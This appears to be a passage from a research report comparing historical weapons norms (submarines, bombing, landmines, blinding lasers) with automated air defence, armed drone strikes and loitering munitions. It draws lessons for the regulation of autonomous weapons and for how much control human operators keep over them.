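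A commission of lawyers wrote a fuller code in 1923, the Hague Rules of Air Warfare. It prohibited bombing to terrorise civilians and required aircrews to hold back if they could not hit a military target without indiscriminately bombing the people around it. Near the front line, however, crews could bomb a town if the troops gathered there seemed important enough. Governments never adopted the rules, but the expectation that air forces should spare civilians was still strong in September 1939, when Britain, France and Germany all accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb them. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway and argued that the city was defended. Scharre and Lamberth think it mattered more that Poland could hardly retaliate.

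Bombers could by then fly much farther and carry much more, but their accuracy had barely improved. British crews attacking German railways and factories in 1940 were in practice bombing the surrounding cities. On 24 August that year, twelve German bombers lost their way at night and hit London by mistake. Britain sent about 100 bombers to Berlin in reply, and both governments soon gave up restraint. The Royal Air Force later estimated that more than 20 German cities had been at least 40 per cent destroyed.

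Legro asks why this accident led to reprisals when an earlier one had not. In May 1940 British aircraft had bombed Mönchengladbach, possibly without authority, and Germany did not retaliate. He again attributes the difference to what each air force had prepared for. The British air force had built itself around attacking the enemy's homeland, while the Luftwaffe mainly expected to support the army. This explanation fits both responses well, but others do too. Churchill had been asking in July about bombing Berlin, with 1 September as the planning date, and Legro concedes that historians disagree about Churchill's motives.

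Heavy use is not enough to make a military practice permanent. By 1945 area bombing, the bombing of whole districts of a city, was ordinary practice, and Cold War plans for nuclear attacks on cities took it further. But in 1977 states banned area bombing by adopting an additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which forbids attackers to treat several separate military targets in a town as one large target.

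Better accuracy has probably made the ban easier to accept and to keep. Wrage's *Compliance with Aerial Bombing Norms* compares the Second World War with the period from 1990 to 2004. Wrage recalls that American bomber crews joked that they could hit any city if it was big enough, whereas a modern crew can aim at a single window. An air force with weapons this accurate gives up little by renouncing area attacks. Governments kept the old permission where they would have had to give up a lot. Britain and France declared that the protocol's new rules did not apply to nuclear weapons, and the United States never joined the protocol.

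The ban has not ended the heavy bombing of towns either. Boillot (2025), in *Ending the Normalisation of Civilian Harm from Explosive Weapons*, speaks for campaigners who think such harm is becoming normal again, and she mainly blames warring parties' disregard for the law. Precision may also have led air forces to see their duty as aiming carefully, and to pay less attention to how many civilians die. If so, a procedural norm about aiming has narrowed the fundamental norm of protecting civilians, though the text of the ban has not changed.

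### Anti-personnel mines

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it, touches it or comes near it. Landmines count as autonomous weapons, so their history is unusually relevant. Governments banned this simple weapon even though many of them already owned it in large numbers.

In 1862, Confederate troops buried shells rigged to explode underfoot, and officers on both sides objected that this was an improper way to fight. The objection faded as the weapon spread. In the Second World War, armies laid millions of anti-personnel mines, partly to stop enemy engineers from clearing anti-tank mines, and afterwards the mines were standard equipment in most armies.

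The first treaty rules on landmines allowed their use but regulated it. A CCW protocol of 1980 forbade directing mines at civilians and required armies to record the minefields they planned in advance. By then armies could scatter thousands of mines at a time from aircraft and artillery, often without knowing exactly where they fell. Many mines stayed active for decades. In the early 1990s, common estimates were that mines killed or injured more than 20,000 people a year, most of them civilians.

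Designers also produced a safer mine, which destroys itself or goes dead after a set time, and a 1996 amended CCW protocol allowed for it. Campaigners and a group of governments that included Canada and Norway then negotiated a complete ban outside the CCW, with no exception for these safer mines. The Red Cross had helped them with a 1996 study arguing that anti-personnel mines had seldom decided a battle. In December 1997, 122 states signed the ban. More than 160 eventually joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

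In 2022, Scharre and Lamberth listed the mine ban among the weapons bans that had largely succeeded. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty, and all five withdrawals had taken effect by the end of February 2026. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. All six governments cited the danger from Russia, which has never joined the ban and has used mines heavily in Ukraine.

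Finland's withdrawal from the mine ban treaty was a response to a threat, and Arthur's mechanism of accumulated users and equipment does not explain it. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining, so it had no large stockpile to protect and would have to buy or make the weapon again. Old habit may have played some part, since Finland had long relied on mines to defend its border with Russia and joined the treaty only in 2012. Threat alone does not explain the decision either, since Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in. The difference could be due to Norway's much shorter border or to its role as host of the final negotiations on the ban in 1997.

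### Blinding lasers

Armies used lasers to measure distances and guide weapons before any of them planned to fire lasers at soldiers' eyes. When states banned that use, armies already had plenty of practice with lasers but had never used them that way on the battlefield.

Sweden and Switzerland worked with the ICRC to draft a resolution against blinding lasers in 1986. Most governments regarded the weapons as science fiction. Campaigners had no victims to point to, so they compared the lasers with the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. In early 1995, two laser weapons that could blind people were advertised for sale, and officials found it harder to call the problem remote. The US Department of Defense reversed its position and cancelled its own research programme. That October, the CCW parties adopted a protocol banning lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness.

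The ban is narrow. It allows dazzlers, which blind people temporarily, and does not cover accidental eye injuries from lasers built for other purposes. Lasers have since become much more powerful, and some armed forces now use them to shoot down drones, but the ban has held. Scharre and Lamberth judge that it has worked remarkably well.

It is harder to say how much of this the protocol achieved. Governments saw limited use for blinding lasers in 1995, and a dazzler disables an enemy for long enough to serve much the same purpose. A ban faces little resistance when few armies want the weapon. The case shows that states can agree on a rule before a weapon arrives, but it provides little evidence about whether such a rule would hold back a weapon that armies badly wanted.

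### Two quick checks

The history of poison gas confirms that mass use does not make a practice permanent. Armies fired 66 million gas shells in the First World War, and gas killed about 90,000 people. In the Second World War, Britain, Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas but hardly used chemical weapons in battle. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this mainly to fear of retaliation, combined with the knowledge that gas would not win the war. They also think enemies could recognise "no gas" as a limit without negotiating, whereas limits on bombing were a matter of degree.

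Expanding bullets show that long, ordinary use need not prevent a ban. Finabel (2026), an organisation of European armies, notes that before the mid-nineteenth century bullets were usually made of soft lead and tended to expand on impact. The 1899 conference nevertheless banned bullets that expand or flatten easily in the body. Armies have mostly obeyed the ban, though police forces routinely use expanding bullets. Lena Trabucco writes for the Hoover Institution that many colonial powers treated the ban as applying only to wars between European nations.

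### The four cases side by side

| Case | Early practice | Early rule | Later reversal | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Warning, search and rescue in 1914 | Prize law, restated in 1922, 1930 and 1936 | Unrestricted attacks in both world wars, though the rule remains in force | A rule unsuited to a vessel that has to hide, armed merchant ships, and German training |
| Aerial bombing | Small, inaccurate raids from 1911 | Five-year balloon ban of 1899, unadopted rules of 1923 | Area bombing from 1940, then its prohibition in 1977 | Retaliation and poor aim, then public revulsion and probably better accuracy |
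| Anti-personnel mines | Decades of ordinary use | Limits on use in 1980 | Complete ban in 1997, then five European withdrawals in 2025 and 2026 | Civilian casualties and campaigning, then the threat from Russia |
| Blinding lasers | None on the battlefield | Ban in 1995 | None | Little military demand and a narrow ban |

Early practice did not permanently set the norm in any of the four cases. It did have influence, most clearly in the German submarine service and the British air force, but governments changed course when the drawbacks changed. The effect of a better weapon depended on whether it made the rules on its use easier or harder to keep. Longer range did not give submarines room to take a merchant ship's crew aboard, but guided bombs let air forces spare neighbourhoods they would once have flattened.

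For autonomous weapons, this suggests looking at how each improvement affects compliance. Software that distinguishes soldiers from civilians more reliably could support a stricter rule, but software that lets one person supervise fifty weapons would make it harder to follow a rule requiring that person to consider each attack.

### Before use or after

In a seminar at Oxford University, Neil Renic grouped weapons laws by whether they came before a weapon was used in battle, during its early and limited use, or after long and widespread use. The ban on blinding lasers came before they were used, while the ban on landmines came long after. Some rules on bombing came before its use and others long after.

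The usual objection to acting early is that people predict badly. The delegates of 1899 banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poison gas, and in 1915 Germany released gas from canisters instead. It is also hard to show that an untried weapon is cruel. The American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan argued in 1899 that nobody could yet prove this of gas shells, because nobody had developed them. Governments may also keep a new weapon simply in case it proves decisive.

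Defenders of early regulation accept most of this but reply that an early rule should be judged by what later negotiators build from it as well as by what it prevents. In 1868, nineteen states banned small exploding bullets. Thirty years later Britain was making expanding bullets at Dum Dum, near Calcutta. Its ministers could truthfully say that these did not explode, but they struggled to deny that the bullets violated the spirit of the earlier ban. The 1899 conference extended the ban to expanding bullets, and by 1907 Britain had accepted it. Defenders make a similar argument about the 1923 bombing rules, which were never adopted. The League of Nations used them to condemn air raids in Spain and China, and a Tokyo court treated them as customary law in a 1963 case about the atomic bombs.

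The argument that early rules lay the groundwork for later ones is convincing for bullets, where people at the time drew the connection themselves. It is weaker for bombing, because hundreds of thousands of civilians died in air raids between 1923 and 1977, and horror at those deaths might have produced the 1977 ban without any earlier draft. The argument also risks being impossible to refute, since any failed rule can be counted as groundwork for a success that has not happened yet. Finally, it relies on the observation that states rarely deregulate a weapon once they have regulated it. The withdrawals from the mine treaty do not overturn this observation, since most members remain, but they show that a well-established ban can lose the states that feel most threatened.

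The mine ban is also evidence that states can give up a weapon long after adopting it, since mines had been in their arsenals for half a century. But the ban came after an enormous number of injuries, which is the best reason not to wait. Scharre and Lamberth see another advantage in acting early, which is that no military service yet depends on the weapon or lobbies for it.

They also suggest that the timing should affect how states write the rule. Drafters who already know a weapon can include detailed definitions and exceptions, as they did for mines and cluster munitions. Drafters guessing at future technology do better to prohibit a purpose, as they did for lasers designed to blind, because technical details go out of date.

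### What four cases cannot prove

The four cases were picked for contrast, are well documented and had dramatic outcomes, so they cannot show how often early practice shapes later rules across all weapons. There are also more possible causes than cases. Crootof lists eight factors, and Scharre and Lamberth add others, such as whether states can check on each other and how many of them have to agree. Several combinations of these factors fit all four outcomes equally well.

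The cases were not independent. The 1899 conference dealt with balloons, gas and bullets together. The conference that adopted the laser protocol in 1995 had met largely to tighten the rules on mines, and its failure to go further on mines helped push the campaign against them outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

Judgments about whether a norm has held also depend on when they are made. An observer in 1918 would have called the ban on gas worthless. One writing about mines in 2012, when Finland and Poland joined the mine ban treaty, would have described a norm that was still gaining ground. Later events could likewise change any conclusion reached about autonomous weapons in 2026.

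Legro's method is stronger than a comparison of different weapons because he compares two countries fighting the same war under the same rule. Differences in the overall stakes of the war therefore cannot explain why the use of one weapon escalated and the use of another did not. But he studies only a few incidents, and Britain and Germany differed in geography as well as training.

### How far the cases resemble software

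A navy needed years to build better submarines, and its rivals could often watch the work. Within a day, a software update can change how thousands of drones choose targets, with nothing visible from outside. Scharre and Lamberth warn that a state could pass an inspection and then install different software.

The main problem with submarines was that the hull had no room for a merchant ship's crew, and new instructions could not have changed that. The German training programme is a closer parallel to software, because Dönitz changed how the submarines were used without modifying them. Bombing is another partial parallel, since a guidance kit can make an old unguided bomb accurate. The 1977 rule applies to the bomb with or without the kit because it governs the attack, not the equipment.

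Landmines are a poor comparison for military AI. Unlike AI software, a simple mine behaves the same way from the day a soldier lays it. Treaty members could count their mine stockpiles and blow them up, but deleting a program proves very little if somebody has kept a copy. A government that left a software ban could also return to the old practice far more cheaply than Finland can replace a million mines.

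Of these cases, the laser ban is the closest to military AI. The same laser may dazzle at one power or distance and blind at another, so its purpose can depend on how its makers and users set it. Likewise, a single setting may determine whether a drone needs a person's approval before it attacks. A rule based on a weapon's purpose can apply to unexpected technology, but it relies on governments being honest about that purpose, and an update can change the purpose after everyone has agreed to the rule.

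One response is to repeat the legal review that states must give new weapons, though the US directive does not specify which updates require one. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) draws on the example of cyber weapons, which also change over time, for guidance on when a learning system needs another review.

Another response is to restrict features that outsiders can observe. Several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile, not only those with nuclear warheads, because warheads were harder to check. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small drones that attack people could likewise ban all small armed drones, however simple their software. Negotiating such a ban now would be harder than proposing it was in 2022, because the armies fighting in Ukraine use enormous numbers of these drones, most of them under a person's control.

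## Case studies of air defence systems and armed drones

Automated air defences and armed drones have both been in service long enough for researchers to compare early and later practice. The evidence on air defence mostly concerns how much a person still decides when a machine has to react within seconds, while the evidence on drones concerns the prior question of when a government may use force at all.

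### How a ship's gun picks a target

The Phalanx is a six-barrelled gun mounted on a ship's deck as a last defence against missiles. One radar searches the sky, and a second follows whatever the first finds. A computer works out each object's speed and course and checks whether it is heading for the ship and moving like a missile. If several objects qualify, the computer ranks them by preset rules. The gun then fires, and the second radar follows both the target and the outgoing bullets so that the computer can correct the aim.

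Larger systems that fire missiles follow much the same steps but make more checks. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) describes how such a system compares a radar contact with approved engagement zones, which rely on data about the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft. Many systems also send out a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. If no answer comes, the aircraft may be an enemy or a friendly jet whose equipment has failed.

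In manual mode the operator of such a system is in the loop, and in automatic mode only on it.

Air defence used to be slower. During the Battle of Britain, staff at a headquarters filtered and plotted radar reports by hand before passing them to fighter squadrons. Supersonic aircraft and better missiles then cut the time available to respond. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying Soviet missiles, which made navies especially worried about their reaction times.

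Several of the short-range systems that Bode and Watts examined reportedly need about six seconds from detecting a target to firing at it. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 1.8 kilometres in that time, and another 1.5 kilometres if an officer thinks for five more seconds. A gun like the Phalanx is effective only at very short range. Navies therefore moved the main decision to before the attack, when the officer decides whether to switch on automatic mode. After that, the officer mostly watches.

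Supervising an automated weapon is difficult. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of work with the US Army's Patriot air defence missile, much of it as a psychologist studying the crews. He quotes a general who described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Supervisors who seldom control the system by hand are slower to notice problems and slower to take over. They also need to understand the software better than an ordinary operator would, because they have to know when to doubt it.

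### What Bode and Watts found

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems, which at least sixty states have operated. Eleven are short-range systems such as the Phalanx, eleven defend a wider area, and six intercept ballistic missiles. They drew on manufacturers' advertising, defence ministries, think tanks, the press and existing databases. For each system they recorded upgrades and, where they could, its response time and the number of targets it can handle at once. Russia's S-400, for example, reportedly responds in nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets.

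They then studied five incidents in detail. In three, air defence crews shot down airliners (in 1988, 2014 and 2020). In the other two, both in 2003, American Patriot units in Iraq shot down friendly jets.

Bode and Watts concluded that people had formally kept the final decision but that the quality of their control had declined. Operators often lacked time to deliberate, did not understand how the software classified targets, and had a poor picture of what was happening around them. Specialists in human performance knew about these problems, yet states kept adding automation without reconsidering whether they should. Bode and Watts infer that states have accepted operators' reduced role, and Bode still argued this in 2025.

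The finding about quality is persuasive for the incidents Bode and Watts studied, but it is harder to say whether it applies more widely. They chose those incidents because something had gone badly wrong. When a supervisor correctly stops an attack, there is usually no public report, so nobody outside the armed forces can say how often supervision works. Brochures also list the machine's fastest response times, and a real crew may have longer to act. Bode and Watts acknowledge that rules of engagement are mostly secret and that a system able to fire automatically may not be used that way.

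Some upgrades have helped the operator. The French Crotale gained an infrared camera, and its manufacturer, Thales, says crews can now see whether a radar contact is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. Thales was advertising its product, but a camera that shows crews what they are shooting at is a step towards more human control.

The inference about acceptance rests on more than a lack of objections, and some of the evidence comes from opponents of autonomous weapons. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to operate within the bounds of meaningful human control. In 2014 a British minister told the House of Lords that even with the Phalanx a person must authorise the release of weapons. In automatic mode, that authorisation may consist only of switching the gun on. American policy exempts supervised defensive systems of this kind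 from the senior review it requires for other autonomous weapons.

The campaigners accepted the two systems because the systems operate within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, target munitions rather than people, and allow a person to override them. These reasons limit how far the precedent reaches. A machine that searches a town would fail at least the first two conditions, so anyone who cites the Phalanx in support of such a machine has to ignore why the campaigners accepted the Phalanx.

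### Which accidents did automation cause?

The clearest case is the American F-18 that a Patriot destroyed on 2 April 2003. A Patriot unit had already shot down a British Tornado in March, and commanders wanted a further check before the system fired again. According to Hawley, they left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that it could not shoot. Radar interference then produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The battalion-level officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's own seeker found the F-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

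Nobody in this chain chose to fire. The commanders' remedy for the first accident helped cause the second, because it added a human step to the automatic mode without making clear what that step would do. An Army board still recommended reprimanding the officer, reasoning that he could have ended the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight.

The loss of the Tornado had several causes. Patriot's software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the jet did not answer the identification query. Bode and Watts report from the British inquiry that the classification criteria covered such missiles from all over the world instead of only those Iraq was thought to have. The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the system, so they fired. The inquiry also listed the condition of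 the Tornado's own identification equipment and the battery's operating by itself as factors. The software's misclassification was the crucial mistake, but a crew with better training and better links to other units might have caught it.

Automation played a smaller part in July 1988, when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew told the captain it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. Aegis had added to the confusion by automatically changing the airliner's track number. The airliner's old number now belonged to an American naval aircraft landing on a carrier.

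Other factors also pushed the captain towards firing. The *Vincennes* was in a skirmish with Iranian gunboats, and the US Navy had loosened its rules of engagement after an Iraqi jet hit the frigate *Stark* in 1987, killing 37 sailors. The captain decided to fire four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar, which is a short time but far longer than the few seconds a Phalanx supervisor gets. A nearby frigate, the *Sides*, had the same radar data but no Aegis system. Its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter.

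The two later airliner shootdowns are weak evidence about automation. In July 2014 a Russian-made Buk missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. The launcher was operating without its usual command vehicle and large radar, and its crew may have mistaken the airliner for a Ukrainian military transport. Nobody has publicly established which mode the launcher was in.

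In January 2020 an Iranian crew with a Tor missile system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. The crew were expecting American cruise missiles, could not reach their superiors and had about ten seconds to decide. Iran's investigators later said the crew had not realigned the radar after moving the vehicle. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile for the software to have confused them. If so, automatic mode might not have fired on the airliner. But Bode and Watts also cite a description of the Tor in which automatic mode targets everything it does not recognise as friendly, and in that case the airliner would have been in just as much danger.

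Bode and Watts say that the same dynamics appear in the loss of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983. That comparison weakens their argument, because a Soviet fighter pilot followed the airliner and shot it down. Frightened people with poor information can misidentify an aircraft even when no software is involved. To show that automation makes such errors more common, researchers would need accident rates for automated and manual systems under similar conditions, and the five cases do not provide them.

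A 2026 incident shows how quickly observers can assume a cause. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced on 2 March that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American jets during fighting with Iran. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* treated a Patriot as the likely cause. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* relayed reports, based on preliminary assessments, that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired all three missiles. If those reports are right, the incident is not evidence about automated air defence.

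There is also a serious argument that more human involvement would sometimes make things worse. An essay in War on the Rocks cites ship self-defence as a task where a person in the loop may do less well than the machine alone. Hawley, though critical of Patriot, accepts that crews could not cope with a mass ballistic missile attack without a high level of automation. Military advantage is therefore enough to explain the six-second response of a ship's gun without appealing to precedent, but it does not explain why the US Army gave Patriot crews less training as the system became more complicated.

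### How far the Army changed its practice

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it initially instructed crews not to use the system's automatic mode. Engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a short-lived American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. At that altitude there was little else to hit by mistake, and almost any risk seemed acceptable in a nuclear war. Patriot operated lower down, among friendly aircraft, and early studies in which Hawley took part suggested that its software could not reliably handle unusual situations.

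The guidance lasted about seven years. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles were too fast for an operator to engage step by step, so Army crews switched Patriot to automatic mode. Officials claimed that Patriot had destroyed 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report later put its success rate below 9 per cent. The Army left the war confident in the automatic mode and then reduced the training and experience of its crews. The lieutenant who decided to fire on the Tornado was 22 and had just finished training.

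This counts against the idea that the first practice sets the norm. The Army dropped the original restriction as soon as it faced a target the restriction did not suit. The second practice lasted. It began in a crisis and gained support from a success rate that was probably wrong.

The Army also had warnings. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automated air defence, but he could not persuade system and training developers to be careful. After the 2003 accidents, a senior member of the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

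Some practices then changed quickly. After the loss of the F-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing on their own authority, even in self-defence. Since a ballistic missile leaves little time to ask permission, this in effect "took Patriot out of the fight". The restriction was still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017. The Army also increased oversight of each decision to fire and began teaching crews how to check the system's classifications instead of assuming they were right.

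Other practices hardly changed. The Army did not substantially lengthen training or adopt the new approaches to it that researchers recommended, and it still rotated soldiers out of the control station before they became really skilled. In tests of software upgrades, crews kept making errors like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

The rule about who may authorise a launch was not locked in, because the Air Force changed it within weeks. The weak training came closer to being locked in. People inside the Army recognised the failure and had more than a decade to act, but made only partial repairs. Hawley identifies obstacles to fixing it, including routine personnel policies that move soldiers to new assignments and a development process whose schedules and budgets leave no room for redesign after testing finds a problem. However, he doesn't estimate what better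 training would have cost, and he is a participant whose advice the Army had ignored. His account is strong evidence that the weak training persisted and moderate evidence that it was locked in.

Hawley adds that officials considered the requirement for "positive human control" satisfied by little more than "a warm body" at the control station. This fits the theory that practice gives vague principles their meaning. Bode and Watts present Patriot as subject to a 1987 American law that requires an "affirmative human decision" before lethal fire. But the text that Hawley reproduces covers only strategic defences against ballistic missiles during or just after their powered ascent, and Patriot intercepts them much later, on the way down. The example is therefore evidence of how officials understood a phrase, but not of practice overriding a statute.

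### From the Vincennes to the Gettysburg

The US Navy responded to the 1988 disaster with a seven-year research project, which led to changes in how Aegis presents information to its users. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg*, of the same class as the *Vincennes*, was under attack in the Red Sea when its crew fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to their carrier. One missile hit a jet, whose two crew members ejected. The other passed within a plane-length or two of a second jet.

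Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the official investigation. The ship's identification equipment and the data network linking ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks, and the network went down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed and mistook one of the jets for an anti-ship missile like those Houthi forces had been firing from Yemen. The investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that the equipment was working. Even after a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", an officer responsible for halting such engagements gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

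In both accidents a tense crew mistook an aircraft for a threat, but the causes were nearly opposite. In 1988 the crew misread a correct display, while in 2024 the crew relied on equipment that was giving them a false picture. Better displays could not have fixed the second problem. The lessons the Navy drew from the 1988 accident were too specific to prevent the one in 2024.

The captain of the *Gettysburg* decided to fire, so the ship was not acting on its own. Task & Purpose quotes the finding that his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent". U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. That summary leaves out the faulty equipment. Bode and Watts had criticised the same tendency to blame people and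 overlook the machinery that shapes their choices, and their criticism seems fair here.

The next generation of air defence will probably use more software to solve the identification problem. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that the US Defense Department is looking for AI that can identify threats amid the confusion of missile defence. Militaries have long responded to the failures of automated systems by adding more automation, and doing so again may still be the right choice. A program that reliably told an F/A-18 from a missile would have prevented the *Gettysburg* accident, if the crew knew when the program had stopped working.

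### American claims about drone strikes

A person controls every shot an armed drone fires, so the precedent concerns when a state may kill rather than how much a machine may decide. Bode and Huelss (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, argue that having drones made targeted killing seem acceptable to some states, which then stretched legal ideas such as "imminence" to justify it. As in their earlier work, they do not call this customary law, but they think it created grey areas in which governments can justify force more easily than before.

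The American position on targeted killing changed between 2001 and 2002. In July 2001 the US ambassador to Israel, Martin Indyk, publicly criticised Israel's targeted killings of Palestinian militants as extrajudicial. On 3 November 2002 a CIA drone destroyed a car in Yemen and killed six men, including Abu Ali al-Harithi, a suspect in the bombing of the American destroyer *Cole*. A UN investigator called the strike an extrajudicial killing. The United States replied that it was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda.

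That reply is one of two arguments American officials have used, one based on armed conflict and the other on self-defence. In an armed conflict, a state may attack enemy fighters without showing that they are about to strike. Outside armed conflict, it has to rely on self-defence, and if the enemy has not yet attacked, the traditional test requires the threat to be imminent. In the 1840s the American statesman Daniel Webster described this as a need to act that was "instant, overwhelming" and left no time to deliberate.

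Successive administrations loosened the second test. The National Security Strategy of September 2002 said the United States had to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to enemies who attack without visible preparation. A Justice Department paper from 2011, made public in 2013, applied a broad version of this concept to American citizens who were senior al-Qaeda leaders. It said a threat could be imminent without clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future, partly because the government might get only a brief opportunity to strike.

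Drones cannot explain all of this. The attacks of 11 September 2001 came between Indyk's criticism and the Yemen strike, and they would have changed American policy whatever aircraft the CIA owned. The 2002 strategy also addressed hostile governments that might acquire weapons of mass destruction, and officials soon used its reasoning to argue for invading Iraq. Israel was carrying out many of its killings from crewed helicopters.

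Drones made strikes on individuals more frequent. Because a drone can circle for most of a day without risking a pilot, a government can wait for one person and strike in places where it would not send troops. The claim that such a strike is justified, once exceptional, then becomes routine, with lawyers, procedures and a standing list of targets. The argument that a government must strike because the opportunity is brief also makes most sense when its forces are already watching from overhead.

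American rules for strikes outside active war zones have changed from one president to the next. In 2013 President Obama required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. President Trump relaxed the rules in 2017, and President Biden tightened them again in 2022. The government has since extended the wartime argument to drug cartels, claiming to be in an armed conflict with them, and since September 2025 American forces have killed people on boats they accuse of carrying drugs. Presidents have easily reversed each other's limits on strikes, but no administration has given up the claim that it has a right to carry them out.

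### Who copied the argument

Britain provides the best evidence that the reasoning spread to other countries. In August 2015 a Royal Air Force drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria, where Parliament had not then approved military action. The prime minister, David Cameron, told Parliament that Khan had been planning attacks in Britain and that the strike was self-defence. In January 2017 the attorney general, Jeremy Wright, explained that the government considered that a threat could be imminent even without specific evidence of where an attack would happen or what form it would take.

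Wright drew on principles that Daniel Bethlehem, a former British government lawyer, had published in 2012 after discussions with officials from several countries. The Obama administration used similar factors in its 2016 legal account, and Australia endorsed them in 2017. These traceable links show influence, but it ran in several directions among close allies. Wright also did not accept every American claim. He maintained that a state may not use force against a threat that has yet to materialise.

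Turkey fits the pattern less well. It makes its own armed drones and has used them heavily against Kurdish militants in Iraq and Syria. But it had already been sending jets and troops into Iraq against the same militants for decades, so it didn't need the example of American drone strikes to attack across the border. When Turkey wrote to the UN in 2015 to justify attacks on Islamic State in Syria, it argued that the Syrian government was neither able nor willing to stop the threat. The United States had made nearly the same argument a year before. The similarity suggests that Turkey borrowed the argument, but it applied to all air strikes, not just those by drones.

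Many other users seem to have adopted armed drones without needing the reasoning that redefined "imminent". Pakistan and Nigeria used them against insurgents on their own territory, so the question of attacking another state did not arise. Azerbaijan used them in 2020 in an open war with Armenian forces.

### Export rules and the appeal of a cheap weapon

Rules on drone exports began as rules on missiles. In 1987 seven governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Its strictest category covers any uncrewed system able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of such systems. Large armed drones such as the American Reaper later fell into that category, although they fly slowly, return to base and are mostly used to drop small bombs.

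American manufacturers complained that the rule was losing them customers to China, which is not a member and was selling armed drones in the Middle East. The United States proposed relaxing the category for slower aircraft, but the members, who decide by consensus, did not agree. In July 2020 the United States announced that it would treat drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as part of the less restricted category. In 2025 it went further and said it would review exports of large drones much as it reviews sales of crewed aircraft.

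The written rule was thus nearly locked in, since a leading member wanted to change it but could not do so without consensus. But that member could reinterpret the text alone, so the restraint itself was not locked in. The threshold had been written for one machine and applied to a later one only by accident, and the restraint lasted only until it became commercially costly. Many newer drones fall below the threshold anyway. Turkey's TB2, which has sold widely, carries about 150 kilograms, and most loitering munitions carry far less.

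The simplest explanation for the spread of armed drones is that they are useful and fairly cheap. A TB2 costs a few million dollars, a small fraction of the price of a modern fighter, and no pilot dies when one is lost. Usefulness and price probably explain most purchases, but they cannot explain why British and Australian lawyers adopted such similar wording about imminence, because a state can buy a drone without revising its view of self-defence.

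Usefulness was not always enough for a country to adopt armed drones either. Germany's armed forces wanted them for about a decade, and the country could afford them. But parliament did not approve the weapons until April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Many German politicians associated armed drones with American targeted killings, and this precedent helped delay approval.

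## Battlefield evidence from loitering munitions, autonomous drones and targeting aids

Researchers who study air defences and remotely piloted drones can draw on accident inquiries and published legal arguments. For loitering munitions, AI-guided drones and targeting aids, they depend mostly on news from recent wars, and the people who supply it often want to sell a weapon or win a war. Evidence therefore counts here as strong if outsiders can check it or opposing sides agree on it, as moderate if several people with first-hand knowledge give the same account, and as weak if it rests on advertising or on one person with a stake in the claim.

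Conduct alone cannot prove a norm, so it also matters whether other armed forces adopted a practice, whether officials defended it as normal, and whether anyone restricted it after criticism.

### The Harpy and the munitions that followed it

The Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s, is the loitering munition that people most often call autonomous. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy radars. It carries a receiver that detects radar signals but no camera, and it dives on a source of the right type. If the radar switches off, the Harpy breaks off the dive and resumes circling.

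Israel exported the Harpy to several countries, including China, India and Turkey, and Taiwan has built its own radar-hunting munition. There is strong evidence that this kind of weapon spread, but little evidence of how armies used it. Bode and Watts (2023) note in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* that it remains unclear whether anyone has fielded such weapons in an autonomous mode.

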